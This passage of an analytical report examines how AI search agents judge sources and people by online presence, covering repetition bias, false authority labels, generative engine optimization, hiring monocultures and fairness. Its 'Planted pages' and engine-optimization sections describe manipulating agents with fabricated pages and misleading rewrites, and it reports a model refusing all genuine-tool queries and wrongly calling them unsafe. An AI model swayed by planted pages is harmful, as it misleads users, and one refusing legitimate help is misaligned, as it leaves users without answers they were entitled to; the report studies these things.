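Schuster and colleagues investigated why repeating a claim can overturn this ranking by setting a government body's claim against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
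| Twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| Once, credited to two users | 6.2 points |

A copy of a text from the same user influenced the models almost as much as a second user did, and a second user had little influence unless the text appeared twice. A careful judge would instead give some weight to a second source and none to a copy. If agents that search the web behave like these models, a biography copied across several event pages could outweigh an official register, and anyone able to plant pages could exploit this.

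Telling the models that repetition "should not influence your choice" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers got better results by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether or not a claim was repeated, and also prompting it to consider the source's credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, even for kinds of source that weren't in the training data. However, the method is designed to preserve the model's other preferences, so it would probably leave the preference for popular sources in place.

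### Experts who are right half the time

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested the effect of the word "expert" by itself. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random, so it was right half the time.

When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a question about a short passage, the models followed them 36.5% of the time. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, they followed it 16.0% of the time, and friends had about as much influence. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the experts added many errors and the other groups added few. On moral questions, where the models were less accurate to begin with, they followed the wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

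In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved toward the human's answer in 81% to 95% of cases if the human was an expert and 28% to 40% if the human was a friend.

Advice should move a judge only if the advisers are more likely to give an answer when it is true than when it is false. It multiplies the odds on that answer by

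(chance of this advice if the answer is true) / (chance of this advice if it is false)

In this experiment the factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so a careful judge who knew how the researchers chose the advice would ignore it.

The models didn't know these experts were useless, though, and couldn't learn it because each question stood alone. Real experts usually do better than chance. If one is right 80% of the time, the factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4. For nine independent experts it is 4⁹, or about 262,000. By that standard, a model that rejects the unanimous view of nine experts more than 60% of the time gives them too little weight. The experiment therefore shows that the expert label influences the models, but not that it influences them too much. On the web, however, a page can call anyone an expert, so an agent has to find out whether the person has earned the label.

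### The same text under another name

When models choose between articles from real outlets, the outlet's name can matter more than the article's text. Khan and colleagues gave models news stories about 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one article. Most of the larger models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names, so models often chose a right-leaning outlet's article when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to be biased toward any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

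Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. Fox News had a high count but was ranked low by the models, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This is some evidence that models don't simply rank outlets by how often they appear in the training text, though the counts cover only mentions near that one phrase.

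Name recognition does matter. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. The organization's record was the same in both cases, so the model gave credit for it only when it recognized the name. Since 53% is close to even, the model seems to have stopped favoring the source rather than started penalizing it. But this is one example, and the model may also trust the account name less because it signals a social media post.

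In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what a searching agent does. Twelve agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers. A separate model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements to work out which websites each agent preferred or avoided. They then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement, and counted how often the agent picked the worse result over the better one.

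| Where the two results came from | Worse result picked (median) |
|---|---|
| Worse from a preferred site, better from an avoided site | 68% |
| Both from neutral sites | 19% |
| Worse from an avoided site, better from a preferred site | 2% |

These figures cover only cases where the agent picked exactly one of the two. Some of the preference may be sensible, because results can differ in ways the user's request didn't mention. But when Song and colleagues swapped the site names on otherwise identical results, every model's choices shifted toward the preferred site's name in every kind of search. GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 points more often under a preferred name than under an avoided one, and a paper 14 points more often.

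Ten of the 12 agents preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, although both are household names, so fame alone doesn't explain their preferences. The study didn't measure how well known each site was, so it can't show whether the agents underrated obscure sites.

An experiment with invented online stores shows how a justified preference can turn into an unjustified one. Researchers trained three small models on 5,000 choices between pairs of stores, in which one store had the better product 80% of the time. Favoring that store was a good rule during training. But when the models later chose between two equally good products, they still picked the favored store 70% to 75% of the time. A model whose training text mostly praises well-known outlets could learn the same shortcut and use it even when it can read the article itself.

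Agents rely more on the shortcut when information is missing. When a user asked for a low price and a product description gave no price, some agents reasoned that the preferred store was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both descriptions made all five models tested less likely to choose the preferred store, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the website had no relation to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other store was usually cheap lowered the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaced one assumption with another. For a nurse with little online presence, a license record or a reference from a former manager might serve the same purpose as the added price, though nobody seems to have tested whether supplying one would help her.

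## Fabricated and purchased online presence

Anyone can buy followers, post the same flattering biography on several sites, or invent an employer and make a website for it. An evaluator that gives higher scores for a larger online presence rewards this, and people with the weakest real records have the most to gain.

Purchased footprints also make honest ones less informative. In the invented example from the first section, 60% of competent consultants and 30% of incompetent ones had a footprint, so finding one raised the chance of competence to 67%. If a quarter of the competent consultants without a footprint and half of the incompetent ones then buy one, 70% of competent consultants and 65% of incompetent ones will have a footprint. Finding one then raises the chance of competence only to 52%, and finding none lowers it to 46% instead of 36%. An evaluator that still uses the old rates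 overrates consultants with a footprint by 15 points and underrates competent consultants without one by ten points, although nothing about the latter has changed.

### Rewriting pages for AI search

The legal part of this market is generative engine optimization, the rewriting of web pages so that AI search engines feature them more. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They gave GPT-3.5 a question and the top five Google results, rewrote one of the pages in one of nine ways, and measured that page's share of the answer's words, with earlier sentences counting for more. An unchanged page had a share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, statistics to 25.2% and citations to 24.6%, while adding keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

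The best result is a relative gain of 41%, the source of the often-repeated claim that optimization raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, points out that the figure applies only to a page the model is already reading. It doesn't mean that the page gets 40% more readers or is more likely to be found.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 16,000 documents, measuring how early the model's answer cited each page, and found much smaller effects. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, all three in product recommendation. The best rewrite moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average, compared with 2.77 places for putting the unchanged page first in the material the model read. The gains also shrank toward zero as more competitors used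 the same method, because one page can move up only if another moves down.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different measures, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. That probably explains part of it. But they also suggest that the earlier study's position-adjusted figures support their own result, even though those figures rose by 41%.

Results also depend on what a rewrite is allowed to add. In the brand swap test, rewrites that kept every fact gained almost nothing. The three most successful methods in Aggarwal and colleagues' study all add material, and Martinez notes that the experiment did not strongly require this material to be true. One example of a rewritten page includes "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" without a source. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that when methods with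 different editing rules are compared, more freedom to edit can be mistaken for better optimization.

That freedom can have a very large effect. *SafeGEO* (2026) tested recommendation agents and found that Google's Gemma 4 put the promoted product in its top three choices in 3.2% of cases with no rewriting, 3.4% after a truthful rewrite, and 75% to 81% after misleading rewrites.

Invented claims don't always help, though. Puerto and colleagues used the original instructions for adding statistics and found that the additions left rankings unchanged or made them worse. Kong, Wang and colleagues got a similar result with current systems in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). For each of 80 invented brands, they published one original page and five rewrites, all for products with the same specifications, and gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The rewrites that added statistics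 included unsupported numbers for all 80 brands, but the engines ranked them first for only 5% to 11% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

CORE, a method that revises its text based on how models rank it, came first for 66% to 76% of brands. The researchers found unsupported numbers in only one of CORE's 80 descriptions, but they didn't check other kinds of claims or the customer reviews, which CORE also rewrote. The test therefore can't show whether CORE came first because of its style or because of invented claims. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same text without web access, usually ranked CORE's version last.

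*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes a method in which the rewriting model is instructed not to make up quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers, but people who sell online visibility have no obligation to follow the same rule.

### False signs of authority and popularity

A single false label can change an agent's choice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, asked models to pick the best paper from a small set. The best one was an accepted paper that reviewers had scored above 7, and the others were borderline rejections with scores of 5 to 6. They then gave one of the weaker papers a false label, either a prestigious affiliation, such as MIT or Google DeepMind, or a claim of popularity, such as 12,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table shows how often each model still picked the best paper.

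| Model | Before and after a false affiliation | Before and after a false popularity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% → 57.0% | 90.0% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 60.0% | 92.5% → 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% → 68.0% | 85.0% → 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 84.0% | 94.0% → 86.0% |

Accuracy fell by 10 to 38 points with the false affiliation and by 8 to 25.5 points with the false popularity claim. The models had no way to check either label, whereas a searching agent could look up the affiliation or count the stars. But people can buy stars, so finding 12,000 of them would confirm the number but not the paper's quality.

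In a hiring version of the test, a made-up recommendation from a chief executive lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 42 points. An invented background at MIT or Google lowered accuracy by about 10 points in two models and slightly raised it in the other two. The background result is harder to interpret because such a background, if true, would make someone a stronger candidate.

False labels matter most when candidates are closely matched. When the weaker job candidates met only one of three criteria instead of two, the labels had almost no effect on GPT-4o. A warning in the instructions also reduced their effect. In paper review, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy loss from 10 points to 3.5 for the false affiliation and from 8 to 4.5 for the popularity claim.

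### Planted pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether fabricated web pages could get an agent to recommend a product or service. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and inserted fabricated pages into saved Google results, so nothing went onto the live web. The table shows how often the agents endorsed the promoted product or service.

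| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text or a misleading search summary (three versions) | 0.3–2.4% | 2.3–18.2% | 0% |
| One page that looked institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% | 0% |
| An authoritative-looking page and two others that cited it | 37.2% | 65.9% | 0% |

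Across all attacks, endorsement rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. When attacks using pages that cited each other failed to win endorsement, the agent's answer still moved noticeably toward the attacker's claim in 15% of cases.

Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the target more often when more distinct sources agreed, in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Showing it the same institutional page two or three times made little difference. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, however, repeated text swayed models even when it came from the same user. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so developers can't assume that either result applies to their own agents.

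The models that best resisted the planted pages did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged those pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. The GPT models searched little, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they relied on information from training. This protects users from invented brands, but it would probably also disadvantage good brands or accountants that the training data doesn't cover.

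The effect of defenses varied by model. Telling the models to scrutinize and cross-check sources lowered endorsement from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Running the models in the standard setup of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, improved results for DeepSeek and MiniMax but made them slightly worse for Gemini. Against the single institutional-looking page, Gemini's endorsement rate rose by 31.8 points.

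The experiment assumed that the attacker had already reached the top results, which is often the hard part, so these rates don't estimate how often agents are deceived in practice. It also covered products and services, and there seems to be no comparable test using planted pages about an invented accountant or doctor. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) comes closer, since it rewrites web pages to raise a political candidate's or party's exposure in AI answers about elections.

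### Invented developers with real jobs

North Korean IT workers have used false online identities to get jobs. According to the US government, they take remote work at foreign companies under other people's names, and their pay helps fund North Korea's weapons programs. A 2022 advisory from the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI described how they build portfolio websites to make their invented developers look credible.

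In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme in which workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States set up shell companies with their own websites, so that the workers appeared to have ties to legitimate businesses. An evaluator that looked up one of these shell companies would have found a website that the accomplices had created.

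KnowBe4, a company that trains staff to recognize security threats, hired a North Korean worker in 2024. By its own account, he passed four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because he was using a real American's stolen identity, and his photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The company caught him after his new laptop began loading malware. The case shows that a determined impostor can supply several kinds of evidence that appear to confirm each other. It doesn't show whether an AI evaluator would have done better, because he was deceiving people.

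### What corroboration costs honest people

The usual proposal is to require confirmation from several independent sources, which makes deception harder because three sources are harder to fake than one. But an agent that only counts sources would accept the three agreeing pages in the test above. It also has to check that the sources are independent, for instance by finding out who runs each site and where each claim first appeared. Chen and colleagues recommend building such checks into the system because instructions alone are not enough.

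Even when well enforced, a rule requiring three independent sources can be harder for an honest person to meet than for an impostor. Suppose that a convincing fake source costs $200. Three cost $600, which is little to pay for a job with a $100,000 salary. An honest nurse can't buy independent coverage without becoming dishonest. If each required source exists for 20% of nurses, and having one doesn't make the others more likely, only 0.8% of nurses have all three. For conference speakers, with a 90% chance of each source, the figure is 73%. These numbers are invented, but each additional required source adds a fixed amount to the impostor's bill while excluding most of the remaining honest nurses.

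Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that best resisted planted pages, also rejected a genuine tool. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations, such as payroll. When the search results included a fabricated add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it all ten times, and Claude refused all ten. But when the results were all genuine, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine or safe. It made no such mistake in small tests with other tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. Still, a test that counted only successful attacks would have given Claude a perfect score. Martinez thinks strict filters against promotional text may similarly penalize small publishers for describing their own products honestly.

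An evaluator can avoid some of this burden by asking for evidence that is hard to fake but easy for an honest person to supply, such as a nurse's license record or a reference from a manager reached through the hospital's main switchboard. The employer must also check that the applicant is the nurse named in the record, which would stop many applicants who use stolen identities. Cleaners and most consultants have no license to check, so an employer may have to rely on a former client or a paid trial.

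## Consequences for fairness and for the range of voices heard

References and license checks matter most to people with little information about them online, who are far more common in some groups than in others. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, don't use the internet. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is also higher in cities than in the countryside (82% against 63%), among men than among women (79% against 74%), and among people aged 15 to 24 than among everyone else (86% against 74%).

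Using the internet is different from appearing on it. A newspaper report on a land dispute may mention a farmer who has never been online, while someone who spends four hours a day in private chats may leave nothing for a search to find. But people who are offline can't put up a profile, answer a false claim or notice that an agent has confused them with somebody else. Evaluators should also consider the income gap when a search finds nothing. In a country where a third of people are online, finding nothing about a midwife is almost no evidence about her skill, for the same reason as with the nurses in the first section.

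An agent can miss a person's online footprint because of the language it is in. If a teacher's only press coverage is in Wolof, an agent that searches in English will probably not find it, and the Luxembourg bank-screening agent, which reads only English, couldn't use it.

### Who gets a Wikipedia page

Wikipedia pages matter more than most web pages because they influence Google's results and developers train models on them. By late 2024, about 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. Its editors expect significant coverage of a person in reliable, independent sources, so someone generally needs to be visible already to get a page that would make her more visible. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) describes how, in March 2014, an editor flagged a page about the physicist Donna Strickland for deletion within six minutes. The page was soon removed, and Strickland still had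 none when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

Tripodi examined 22,174 Wikipedia biographies that editors had proposed for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. More than 25% of these were about women, compared with only 17% to 18% of all biographies on the site. Editors then kept about 25% of the women's pages and 17% of the men's, which suggests that a larger share of the nominated women than of the nominated men met Wikipedia's own standard.

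Both comparisons have other possible explanations. Editors may nominate new pages for deletion more often than old ones, and women had a larger share of the new ones. If the number of biographies grew by 15% over the period (an invented figure), about 28% of the new ones were about women, and that alone could explain their share of the nominations. The higher survival rate may be partly due to Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes women's biographies and alerts its members when someone nominates one. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) handles the first problem better because it measures how quickly each page reaches a deletion debate. It found that editors nominated women's biographies faster than men's.

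In a preliminary analysis, Tripodi also saw patterns of racism and anti-Semitism in the nominations for deletion. For example, editors routinely nominated Gambian soccer players who would not pass as white, even though international newspapers had covered them extensively.

Volunteer editors can reverse a gender gap in Wikipedia coverage. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers* (2026) describes a census of 5,825 biology professors at 146 American research universities, in which 9.4% of the women and 7.5% of the men had a Wikipedia biography. Editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 women's pages created since 2015, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Without those 78 pages, the women's rate would have been about 5.7%, below the men's. An agent that treats a Wikipedia page as a sign of standing is therefore partly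 measuring whether a volunteer took an interest. Because more than nine in ten of these professors have no page, lacking one is very weak evidence against any of them.

### People who stay out of view on purpose

Some people have little online presence because a larger one would put them in danger. A nurse who has left a violent husband may ask her hospital to remove her name from the staff page. An evaluator that lowers her score because she is hard to find online penalizes her for protecting herself, and one that asks her to explain the gap may force her to tell a potential employer about the abuse. People also take less extreme precautions that reduce their visibility. Tripodi cites research that women who edit Wikipedia often keep to its "quiet corners" to avoid harassment.

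Building an online presence is poor advice for such people. The profiling agent in the first section assembled a stranger's public details for less than three dollars, and a violent husband could use such an agent too. A private reference gives the employer evidence about the nurse without revealing her workplace to her husband.

### Two fairness standards that can conflict

One standard of fairness is equal treatment at equal content, where two people with the same evidence get the same verdict. Swap tests check for this. Another is equal accuracy across groups, where the rate at which the evaluator wrongly rejects competent people is the same in every group, and so is the rate at which it wrongly accepts incompetent people. An evaluator that relies on web pages may be unable to meet both standards.

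Suppose there are 200 electricians in a city and 200 in the countryside, and half of each group is competent. In the city, 80% of the competent electricians and 20% of the incompetent ones have a web page that describes their work. In the countryside, 40% of the competent ones and 10% of the incompetent ones do. Four in five electricians with a page are competent in both places, so a page is equally good evidence of competence in each. The table compares three rules for deciding whom to accept.

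| Rule | Competent electricians rejected (city, countryside) | Incompetent electricians accepted (city, countryside) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone with a page and nobody else | 20%, 60% | 20%, 10% |
| Also accept two in three rural electricians without a page, at random | 20%, 20% | 20%, 70% |
| Ignore pages and use a reference that is right 90% of the time for everyone | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |

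The first rule treats the same evidence the same way, but it rejects competent electricians three times as often in the countryside as in the city. The second rule removes that gap, but it accepts seven in ten incompetent rural electricians. It also gives rural electricians without a page a chance of being accepted, while rejecting all urban ones without a page. The third rule treats the same evidence the same way and also avoids the gap between competent rural and urban electricians. These two standards conflict when web pages cover one group better than the other. Evidence that covers both groups equally well can remove the conflict, whereas adjusting the verdicts only replaces some errors with others.

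Whether the second rule violates equal treatment depends on what counts as content. Few people would object to an evaluator that considers where an electrician works, since an electrician with no search results has a 20% chance of being competent in the city and a 40% chance in the countryside. If the two groups were men and women, the same adjustment would still improve the estimate, but it would mean judging individuals by their sex, which discrimination law generally forbids.

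### Whether a machine can commit testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes testimonial injustice, a wrong that error rates don't capture. It occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's social identity. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. Fricker argues that, besides convicting an innocent man, the jury wrongs Robinson as someone who knows things and can tell others.

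Fricker's account only partly fits an AI evaluator. The person it scores has usually told it nothing, so it has no testimony to disbelieve. But Fricker allows for cases in which prejudice keeps anyone from asking for a person's word, and a system that never recommends a good rural electrician affects him in a similar way. An agent that discounts what a person writes on her own website comes closer to ordinary disbelief, although it has a decent reason, since people can write whatever they like about themselves.

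Prejudice is the harder condition to meet. Fricker does not count an innocent mistake as testimonial injustice, and applying consultants' rates to nurses looks like an innocent mistake. There are two replies. First, a machine can pass on someone else's prejudice. If an editor deletes a physicist's page because she is a woman, and an agent later lowers her score because it finds no page, she has still lost credibility because of prejudice. Second, a company is no longer innocent once it learns that its product underrates people with little online presence and keeps selling it unchanged.

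A thin footprint is not a social identity the way race or sex is. Fricker considers prejudice most serious when it affects a person in many parts of life, such as work, housing and the courts, and less central when it is confined to one narrow setting. By that standard, a bias against thin footprints becomes more serious as more institutions search the web before dealing with people. Fricker's concept therefore fits the institutions that rely on the scores better than the software that produces them. It also gives those institutions a reason to let people respond to a low score, even when the responses would do little to improve accuracy, because otherwise they judge people without hearing from them.

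### One vendor and 156 employers

An applicant can recover from one employer's mistake by applying elsewhere, unless the other employers make the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its data come from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions.

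The applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 out of 1 got a recommendation. On average, 42% of applications didn't get one, which the researchers consider equivalent to rejection because employers had too many applications to read.

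They tested for racial disparities with the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to decide which hiring procedures to scrutinize. A procedure has an adverse impact on a group if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. The rule does not depend on the content of the applications or the accuracy of the decisions. If the two sets of electricians were racial groups, accepting only those with a page would select 50% of one group and 25% of the other, which would clearly fail the test.

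When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the software passed. It recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, so even the lowest rate was 90% of the highest. But pooling can hide discrimination. Software that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still select both sexes at the same overall rate. The researchers also tested each position separately.

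| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes the second-row figures as shares of applicants, which understates how many people these positions affected. The true extent may be even greater, because only 40% of applicants reported their race and the analysis excludes positions where fewer than 30 did.

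The games didn't overtly reveal anyone's race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. A screening method can therefore produce racial gaps without any obvious racial cue, and web footprints could do the same. But the study has no data on how well people did the jobs, so it can't show whether the models were less accurate for Black and Asian applicants. Adverse impact alone also doesn't make a procedure illegal.

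### Rejected everywhere

People who applied for several positions got the same verdict from all of them more often than chance would predict. The software passed about half of applications, so chance can be approximated by a separate coin flip for each verdict. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 6% for coin flips. Among those who applied for exactly ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.1% for coin flips, but this group had only 522 people, so the 4% is about 21 people.

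In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections were consistent with each company deciding independently. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this result with their own data, where they suggest the excess may be a distinctive effect of using one vendor.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems because the earlier experiment used invented applicants who were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant will often be rejected everywhere even if every employer judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure ability, so they can't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

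The company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, which made repeated mistakes likely. Someone who played badly one afternoon could be judged on that result for almost eleven months of job hunting.

Applying more widely reduced the risk of being rejected everywhere. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited the simulation to models for jobs each person might plausibly have applied for. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

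It is not obvious that a shared algorithm wrongs the people it excludes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kyle Behm, who applied to firm after firm that used the same algorithm. It seems to have downgraded him because of a mental health condition. If the algorithm was wrong about him, each firm that used it repeated the error. But a shared algorithm doesn't by itself reduce the number of jobs, so someone else got each job that Behm lost. The objection to sharing an algorithm therefore has to be about how the losses are distributed. One person who loses all ten chances is probably much worse off than ten people who each lose one.

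Employers can lose as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire in turn, each taking its favorite remaining candidate. Each firm can use a shared algorithm's ranking or a less accurate ranking of its own. The firms can make worse hires overall when they all use the algorithm, even though it is more accurate. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, every firm that uses it passes her over, whereas a firm with its own ranking might rank her higher.

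### What must hold for web search

The pymetrics models scored how people played games and never searched the web. The finding on total rejection would apply to web search only if evaluators at different employers found much the same pages about an applicant and responded to a small online presence in much the same way. Employers would also have to reject applicants with low scores without looking further.

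The first condition is easy to meet, because all the evaluators search the same web. Ten employers with software from ten different vendors could all find the nurse's single staff page. Suppose that a fifth of applicants to these employers have thin footprints, and that each employer's evaluator rejects 90% of them and 40% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is then 50%. After applying to all ten, 35% of the people with thin footprints have received only rejections, compared with about one in 10,000 of the others.

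The second condition is less certain. Privacy International found that hiring platforms gave identical CVs different scores. Such inconsistency would help people with little online presence, because a low score on one application would not necessarily mean a low score on the next.

The racial disparities would carry over to search-based evaluators only if the online footprints of equally able applicants, or the way evaluators read them, differed by race. The pymetrics data don't cover online footprints, so they can't show whether this is true. But an audit of search-based evaluators should copy the study's method and test each job separately, since a thin footprint means something different for a software developer than for a warehouse worker.

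### How many different sources AI search uses

People who rely on AI search for advice can also be worse off if it sends them all to the same few experts. Epistemic diversity, the variety of people, sources and views that someone consults, is useful because independent advisers make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. Asking one of them three times still gives the right answer only 70% of the time. But adding less reliable experts can make the result worse. If two of the three are right only 55% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the best expert alone.

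The largest comparison of AI search with ordinary search suggests that AI search draws on a narrower range of websites. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran more than 11,000 real English-language queries through Google, simulating searches from 243 countries. When Google showed an AI Overview, they compared the websites linked in it with those on the first page of ordinary results. The AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 websites with the most traffic more often than the ordinary results did, and to other websites less often.

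The shift toward popular websites also came with fewer links to high-credibility sources. This finding is less certain because the credibility ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites, and the researchers grouped medium-credibility sources with low-credibility ones.

The result for the most obscure websites is also uncertain. Aral and colleagues treat a website as obscure if it is missing from a list of the million most popular. In their description of the data, 23.3% of websites in AI Overviews are obscure, compared with 21.2% in ordinary results, which is the reverse of their main finding. The difference may arise because the main comparison uses shares calculated for each query and then averaged.

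The same study measured how much the parts of a result differ in meaning. The parts are the sentences or bullet points of an AI Overview, or the snippets on a page of ordinary results. A program calculates how similar every two parts are. With *n* parts, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and

variety = sum over all pairs of (1 − similarity) / number of pairs

Variety is the average of one minus each similarity, so three sentences with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 have a variety of (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3, or 0.4. AI Overviews scored lower than ordinary results on every topic, even after the researchers paraphrased both kinds of text with the same software, so a uniform writing style doesn't explain the gap. But the measure doesn't distinguish a variety of views from a lack of focus. A page of ordinary results can score well because half of them are off the subject.

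In a smaller study, Omena, Tucci and Kishwar put the same six prompts to GPT-4o's web search repeatedly between December 2024 and July 2025. They report in *Before AI agents act for us*, an article published by King's College London, that the model reused about 55% of its sources from one round to another. When they challenged its credibility or asked it to justify its choices, it cited sources it had not otherwise cited, including a Harvard library guide.

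Some reuse of sources is sensible, since a good librarian also recommends the same books to people who ask the same question. All the prompts were about generative AI or GPT-4o's own search function, and the article doesn't compare GPT-4o's sources with those of an ordinary search engine. Challenging the model didn't consistently improve its sources, as the last two prompts, which questioned its credibility, brought in journalism but no academic sources. The study shows that GPT-4o could reach a wider range of sources than it used by default, so users may get more variety by asking for it.

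Other research suggests the opposite. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that AI search engines return a more diverse set of websites, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* argues that niche websites will benefit. The studies cover different systems, but their conclusions could differ even for the same system, because an engine can cite more websites and still favor popular ones. For example, one engine might give half of its 1,000 links to Wikipedia and one link each to 500 small websites, while another spreads 1,000 links evenly over 200 medium-sized websites. The first engine cites more than twice as many websites, but it also gives a far larger share of its links to a single popular website.

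None of these comparisons counts people or opinions. The scholar audits do count people, and they found lists that leaned toward established names.

### How a small lead can grow

An AI system's recommendations can change what it finds later. For example, a journalist might ask it for an expert, interview the person it names and publish an article that appears in later searches. If one of two equally good experts starts with slightly more web pages about them, that difference can grow in this way.

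Suppose that one expert has 60% of the visibility and the other 40%, and that each round's attention determines visibility in the next. If attention follows the square of visibility, an expert with a share *v* will next have

*v*² / (*v*² + (1 − *v*)²)

For the leading expert, this gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The table compares this with proportional attention and with a gentler version of the squared rule, in which old pages stay online. In that version, the experts start with 60 and 40 pages, and each round adds 100 more.

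| Leading expert's share | Attention follows the square of visibility | Attention is proportional to visibility | Squared rule, but old pages stay online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one round | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 60% | 69% |
| After three rounds | 96% | 60% | 72% |

The experts are equally good, so none of the growth reflects merit. Proportional attention leaves the gap unchanged, so the second expert stays at 40% indefinitely.

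Real attention could follow either pattern. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited top-ranked pages far more often than lower ones, so a small difference in rank can matter a lot. But in the Italian brand audit, the most popular fifth of brands appeared at most 2.8 times as often as the average brand, which is probably less than their lead in popularity. If experts were like those brands, AI search would narrow the gap among the people it names, though those it never mentions might still get no attention.

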